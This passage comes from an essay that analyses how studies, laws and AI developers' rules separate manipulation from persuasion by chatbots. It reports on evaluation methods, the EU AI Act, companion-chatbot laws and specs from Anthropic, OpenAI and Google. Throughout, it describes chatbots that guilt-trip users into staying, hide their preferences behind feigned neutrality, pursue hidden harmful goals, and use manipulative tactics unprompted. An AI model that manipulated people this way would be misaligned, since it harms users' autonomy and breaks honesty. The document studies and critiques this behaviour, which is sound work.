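The ranking may be useful, but the scores are hard to interpret on their own. Under the judge's instructions, one extra empathetic sentence can count as manipulation, and the judge should not "give 0 lightly". One of the highest-scoring strategies is "strategic sandbagging", meaning here that the chatbot hides a preference behind apparent neutrality. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for this strategy went up. They suggest that this may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation, in which case the judge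 can mistake real neutrality for feigned neutrality.

CogManip also reports that users resisted less when they faced models with higher manipulation scores, with a very strong correlation of −0.89. But the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance, and a judge who thinks a chatbot is very manipulative will probably also think that the user gave in. The simulated user also had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted one of the user's weaknesses. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a real person near retirement would respond.

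Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation between the human scores and GPT-4o's was 0.46. The researchers call this strong evidence that GPT-4o is a reliable judge. The agreement wasn't due to chance, but either set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

The human scores aren't a firm standard either, because people often disagree about tactics. In the sample that Shen and colleagues checked, two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of the chatbot's turns. They agreed more often about whether the chatbot was pursuing a hidden goal, giving the same rating out of five in 13 of 17 conversations. It seems easier to notice that a chatbot is pushing in some direction than to name the tactic it is using.

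*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes similar difficulties. Two of its authors labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly better than chance. The team gave up on detecting tactics from the text and instead had the chatbot record, before each reply, which tactic it planned to use.

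Labeling is difficult partly because the same sentence can be evidence or a trick. Shen and colleagues' list of tactics includes the appeal to authority, with the example of a chatbot saying that leading researchers at Harvard have found its approach to be the most effective. That claim is relevant information if true and a lie if false, so annotators who see only the conversation would have to look up the research to know which label to use.

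Labels are also only weakly related to how much people's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion to all 1,035 of their conversations. Eight had almost no relationship with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of only 0.14. Direct predictions of the change by language models did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. However, the models had each person's starting rating, which helps by itself because someone who starts at 95 can't go up by much.

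### How a mind was changed

The labels can be correct even when tactics correlate weakly with belief change, because manipulative tactics can fail and good arguments can succeed. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the attempt and the outcome separately, and treat the attempt as a harm even if nobody's belief changes.

Manipulation can also succeed without changing a rating, so a study that measures only changes in ratings would miss it. Suppose a user is beginning to doubt a risky investment, and the chatbot flatters her until the doubt goes away. She rates the investment 80 out of 100 both before and after the conversation.

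Measuring how long the change lasts also does little to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. That matters a great deal to a political campaign, but a false belief can last as long as a true one, and a person may forget a sound argument within a week.

Asking people what changed their minds is a little better. Costello and colleagues did this and found that belief fell more among people who mentioned facts and arguments. But people can only report the influences they noticed, and most people who talked to the manipulative shopping agents thought they had received helpful advice.

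A more promising method is to tell people how the chatbot is trying to influence them and measure how much of the effect remains. In the conspiracy experiments, people changed their minds just as readily when they knew that the AI intended to persuade them. The DISARM study tried something similar with 488 people and a chatbot that had a hidden harmful goal. Without any warning, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting. When they were shown its tactics and hidden goals on screen during the conversation, they moved only 3.3 points. This is what we would expect if knowing how a chatbot is trying to influence them makes people much harder to manipulate but no harder to persuade with reasons.

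The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though. Researchers in the conspiracy experiment told people only that the AI would try to persuade them. The DISARM screen warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative and pointed out suspicious phrases, which might make people distrust even sound advice. To test this, researchers would need to add the same warnings to an honest chatbot with good arguments. If its influence also fell from 15 points to 3, the warnings would be making people distrust honest and manipulative chatbots alike.

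A researcher cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation by ratings alone. Suppose Daniel rates his confidence in the fire doors at 40 out of 100, listens to Ruth and raises it to 70. The researcher would record a shift of 30 points whether Ruth showed him all ten measurements or only the nine that passed.

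## How law and developers' rules separate manipulation from persuasion

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025. Some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and AI developers publish their own rules for how their models may influence people. The people who write these laws and rules have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, as philosophers do, but in words that a regulator or a model can apply.

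### The two bans in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply to putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. A practice is illegal only if it meets every condition in one of the columns below.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
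| Aim or effect | To distort someone's behaviour materially, whether as the objective or only as the effect | The same |
| Damage to the decision | The person becomes appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and makes one they otherwise wouldn't have made | No separate condition |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person or someone else, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

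The Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without this addition, the first ban would have covered very little, since people can read nearly every message a chatbot sends.

The Forum describes the first ban as aimed at AI that manipulates people without their noticing, which is close to the view that manipulation must be covert. But in the wording reproduced in *Article 5*, only the subliminal techniques have to work "beyond a person's consciousness". The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so the ban could cover open guilt trips.

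Lawyers disagree about whether the first ban requires intent. The Future of Privacy Forum holds that it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidance as requiring the provider or the deployer to intend significant harm. The Forum's reading fits the Act better, because a practice can fall under the ban if it has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not its objective, and under the preamble the harm need not be intentional.

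If Helen's chatbot learned its line by trial and error, the company could still argue that nobody acted "purposefully". Klenk would answer that the line has the function of keeping her there, whatever the staff intended. A regulator could make the same argument, but a court might not accept it.

### What the Commission means by lawful persuasion

On 4 February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions. Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding, and DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Commission had approved but not formally adopted them when they were published. The third part of the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* covers these two bans.

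The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World summarises as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. The persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but must be open about the aim, give relevant and accurate information, and leave the other person able to weigh it and choose freely. These conditions are very close to our four questions about truth, relevance, openness and freedom to refuse.

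Some lawyers would define acceptable influence more narrowly. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports on research by Théo Antunes, who distinguishes five forms of AI influence and treats only persuasion, which he defines as convincing through logical reasoning, as positive. His definition would exclude what Mike did when he spent a weekend making his daughter feel guilty about the money she embezzled. The Commission's could include it, since her guilt was deserved and relevant to the decision.

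Much influence that fails the Commission's test of persuasion is still legal because of the Act's harm condition. Privacy World points out that the guidance could be read as permitting manipulation for the user's own benefit, or to provide a better service. An app that used invented statistics to frighten people into going to bed earlier would be deceiving them, but it would break Article 5 only if significant harm was likely. The ban therefore suits people who care most about manipulation's consequences, but those who think manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them will find it too narrow.

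### A goodbye answered with guilt

Suppose Helen lives in Ireland and complains to the regulator that a chatbot told her "I'll be so lonely if you go". If the company's employees wrote the line because it keeps people talking, the technique is purposeful. It is also deceptive if they don't believe the chatbot can be lonely. The objective is clear too, because they wanted her to keep talking.

It is harder to show that Helen would have left without this reply. The guilt message in the Jessie experiment added too little time for a regulator to assume that such a message explains Helen's half hour. But the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group. If the company compared different replies before choosing this one, its records would show how much longer users stayed because of it.

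The condition about informed decisions fits some users better than others. A user who believes the chatbot will be lonely is badly informed, but one who stays in the conversation from weakness of will has all the information she needs. To apply the condition to her, the regulator would have to argue that being unable to act on what she knows also makes her less able to make an informed decision, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

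The claim is weakest on significant harm. Losing half an hour's sleep almost certainly isn't enough. The preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, so a stronger complaint would concern someone who lost sleep every night for a year, or who gave up her friends for the chatbot. The regulator would then need evidence that the chatbot's pleas caused the harm, and research on the long-term effects of companion chatbots is still mixed.

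Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't help Helen much either. EPR's summary of the ban lists vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation. It doesn't list loneliness, although that may be what makes a companion chatbot's plea effective. A 13-year-old would be covered, and so might a man like Thongbue Wongbandue, whose thinking was impaired after a stroke. The harm in a case like his was clearly significant, but lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot "exploits" a disability if it sends the same invitation to everyone and only a confused person acts on it.

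An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, may suit Helen better. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers to make commercial decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. In guidance from 2021, the Commission counted continuing to use an online service as such a decision.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's bans. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the rules on fines have applied since August 2025. The Act lets Helen complain to an authority but gives her no right to compensation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the digital omnibus, which would postpone many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems but leave the two bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged.

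### Laws written for companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human and should take a break. Anyone injured because a company broke these rules can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

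None of this would help Helen, who is an adult and knows she is talking to a chatbot. The law would have been more useful against a chatbot like "Big sis Billie", which claimed to be a real woman. An earlier version of the bill would have done more about engagement by requiring companies to take steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

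New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires the chatbot to tell every user, adult or child, that it isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. These reminders wouldn't correct a user's belief that the chatbot loves them, like the one alleged in the Gavalas lawsuit. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, comes closer to addressing Helen's problem because it targets "manipulative engagement techniques", but it covers only those used on minors.

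In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft names emotional manipulation, and it prohibits false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour and "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. Providers may not design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. Services must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

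One provision of the draft seems to fit Helen's case. A service that offers emotional companionship must be easy to leave and may not obstruct people who want to go. If a user asks to leave by pressing a button or using a keyword, the service must stop promptly. A regulator could check this from a transcript, without finding out what the company intended or how much harm it did. But Helen only typed that she was going to bed, so a company could argue that she hadn't used the keyword, or that a sad reply doesn't stop anyone from closing an app.

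The Chinese draft's rule about goodbyes is easy to apply, but a company could obey it and start pleading earlier, when the user first mentions being tired. Article 5's general ban would cover both tactics, but it is harder to apply because someone would have to prove all its conditions.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who has written extensively about nudges, argues for a right not to be manipulated. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he describes manipulation as a form of trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He doesn't claim that this covers everything people call manipulation. A legislator can use a definition that picks out the cases worth preventing, even if philosophers can find exceptions.

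He gives two arguments for a moral right not to be manipulated, both from his earlier article "Manipulation as Theft". The first is that manipulation, like lying, insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second concerns welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so they tend to do worse when an outsider's choice replaces theirs. Even a well-meaning manipulator should therefore hesitate, since he may be wrong about what is good for the other person.

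Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right. A general law against manipulation could be too vague for anyone to know how to obey it, and so broad that it would cover ordinary advertising and courtship. The law doesn't punish every lie or cruelty either. He therefore suggests starting with particular practices, especially those in which the manipulator takes something from the victim, as a thief does. Examples include hidden charges and subscriptions that take one click to start but a long phone call to cancel.

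This is a sensible start, but it fits companion chatbots poorly. If a company tricks Helen into paying for another month, we know how much money it took and how to return it. If it tricks her into staying for half an hour, it may have earned a fraction of a cent from advertising, and it can't return the sleep she lost. His definition also largely leaves out pressure. A chatbot that truthfully threatens not to talk to Helen tomorrow is pressuring her without tricking her.

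### What Anthropic allows Claude to appeal to

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, contains the most detailed account of manipulation among the developers' rules considered here. Anthropic published the current version in January 2026 and uses it in training. It permits Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only through legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are "accurate and relevant".

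That phrase combines our first two questions and is close to Noggle's view that an emotional appeal can be legitimate if the emotion fits the facts. It would allow Claude to tell someone that people are sleeping in a building with faulty fire doors. It doesn't explicitly require the emotion to be proportionate, so an accurate plea like Yun's could still lead someone to give the matter too much weight. Another part of the constitution partly addresses this by ruling out false impressions created by selective emphasis.

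Under the constitution, Claude should never try to convince people that something is true through "appeals to self-interest (e.g., bribery)". Claude may tell Daniel that reading the measurements will spare him trouble later, because that is a reason to act. But it may not offer him money to believe that the doors are safe, because the money isn't evidence that they are.

Read literally, the sentence doesn't cover Ruth's actual offer of £500 for Daniel to sign regardless of what he believed. Askell and colleagues do list "blackmail, bribery, or intimidation" elsewhere, as illegitimate ways to gain influence over officials or institutions, but Daniel isn't an official and Ruth only wants a signature. Claude should presumably still refuse to make the offer, but it would have to infer that from the constitution's general instructions to avoid harm and act as an ethical person would.

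The constitution defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This resembles the first family of philosophical accounts and has the same weakness, because the plea to Helen doesn't literally bypass her reason. The definition also depends largely on the word "illegitimate" but doesn't explain which means are illegitimate. Wood made this complaint about definitions with a moral verdict built into them.

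Askell and colleagues accept that the line is hard to draw and offer a rule of thumb. It is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. This is a better test of openness than asking whether the influence is hidden. A doctor may not explain why he chose a gentle tone, but his patient probably wouldn't mind learning the reason, whereas Helen might mind a good deal learning why the chatbot said it was lonely. The rule works less well for someone who guilt-trips people openly and sees nothing wrong with it.

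Operators can change much of Claude's behaviour, but they can't have it psychologically manipulate users against their own interests. The rule's examples are false urgency, exploiting emotions, threats and dishonest persuasion, though most philosophers class threats as coercion. The phrase "against their own interests" leaves open whether an operator could have Claude manipulate users for their own good, such as to make them take their medicine. Claude's own honesty standard is stricter and rules that out too.

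Operators can also give Claude a relationship persona for a companion app "within the bounds of honesty". If Helen had asked for a drama about a lonely robot, the line would be part of a performance that both sides understood. The constitution doesn't treat such lines as lies, much as Baron makes an exception for games and the theatre. If she is using the app as a confidant, it is harder to decide what honesty requires, because Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude is conscious and so can't simply declare that a plea of loneliness from Claude would be false. The message would still break the rule that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, because a trusted friend would let her go to bed.

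The constitution sets seven hard constraints, things Claude must never do whatever the argument, such as helping to build weapons that could cause mass casualties. They don't include a ban on manipulation or a general requirement to be honest, although Askell and colleagues want honesty to work almost like a hard constraint. The honesty rules apply only to what Claude itself asserts. If a user wants help manipulating somebody else, Claude has to weigh the likely harm against the benefits. So it may write a research report on manipulative tactics, but it shouldn't help anyone push another person into self-harm.

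### OpenAI's Model Spec and the question of whose agenda

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It lists this among the principles it says apply to all uses of its models, but does not define manipulation there.

The more specific rules are instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an early 2025 version under which the model should help users find the truth and avoid steering them with an agenda of its own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and emphasising facts selectively. These examples are mostly forms of trickery. A chatbot that chose the 10% figure to put a patient off treatment, as the doctor did, would break this rule.

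The rule covers the model's own agenda, but Helen's trouble comes from the company's agenda. OpenAI calls the businesses that build products on its models developers, and ranks their instructions above those of users. It acknowledges that users may not be able to see these instructions and that developers and users may have different goals. It still gives developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose out in an open market. A company may well lose users if its chatbot refuses to discuss the weather, but it is less likely to lose them if the chatbot always has one more thing to tell them, because people in De Freitas's experiments didn't hold that against the company.

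OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section called "Respect real-world ties" as discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if someone sees the assistant as a kind of companion. OpenAI placed the section at the "root" level, which neither developers nor users can override. A company running Helen's chatbot on an OpenAI model therefore couldn't remove this limit by giving the model a needy personality. The section targets a result, dependence, so a regulator or researcher can apply it without first deciding whether a sentence is manipulative, but it doesn't cover a lie that makes nobody dependent.

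In March 2026 OpenAI also changed one of its models to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". Like the chatbots' promises of one more thing, these phrases work by making users curious. OpenAI's notes describe the change as an improvement in tone and don't mention manipulation.

The early-2025 version also had a rule that thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". The model could write persuasive political material, even one-sided material, for a general audience, but not material aimed at swaying a particular person or demographic group. This distinction is easy to apply, but it may be the wrong one. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling models to concentrate on facts increased their persuasiveness more than giving them information about the listener did.

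### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google's rule covers what a model can do, not how it should behave. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. The current definition is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

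The definition requires "manipulative capabilities" but doesn't explain what makes a capability manipulative. The rest would apply equally to a model that changed people's minds with excellent arguments for a terrible policy. This may not matter much for a safety threshold, since the company wants to know how much damage a model could do, and a persuasive model could do a lot if misused. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lists harmful manipulation as a major risk and names persuasion as one of the means. Neither text would help someone decide whether a particular message was fair.

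Google classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that people would use the model to cause harm. Its separate thresholds for misaligned models cover stealth, awareness of their situation and the ability to speed up AI research. A model that manipulated people for its own purposes would not clearly fit the framework unless it also undermined human control. Ordinary pleas from a companion chatbot fall below the manipulation threshold, no matter how many people receive them, unless someone can show severe harm.

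If a model nears the threshold, Google analyses the risk and plans a response. If the model reaches it, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, because manipulation does its damage slowly and society has other defences. Google labels the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially.

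### Whether anyone tests compliance

Google has the most direct test of manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2026). It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well they work on people, not whether the model complies with a code of conduct. In this research, by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini sometimes used such tactics even when nobody had told it to.

OpenAI tests its models against the whole Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI models to help write 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters.

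*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. In its main comparison, each developer's own model judged whether the answers followed that developer's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% compliance with an earlier Anthropic constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. A model may miss the same problems its developer misses, so these scores are better evidence of whether a company's models interpret its rules consistently with one another than of whether the rules protect anyone.

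GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence that models follow their developers' specifications. It distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about what developers do to produce that behavior. For manipulation, the second kind would include what a company rewards in training. Outsiders can test how often a chatbot pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, but only the company can show whether it trained the model on how long people stayed.

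Even the behavioural tests leave out the situation that matters most here, which is a long conversation like Helen's. She had been talking for an hour before she said she was going to bed. The conversations in OpenAI's public test are short and simple, and they don't include users trying to trick the model or agents that act in the world.
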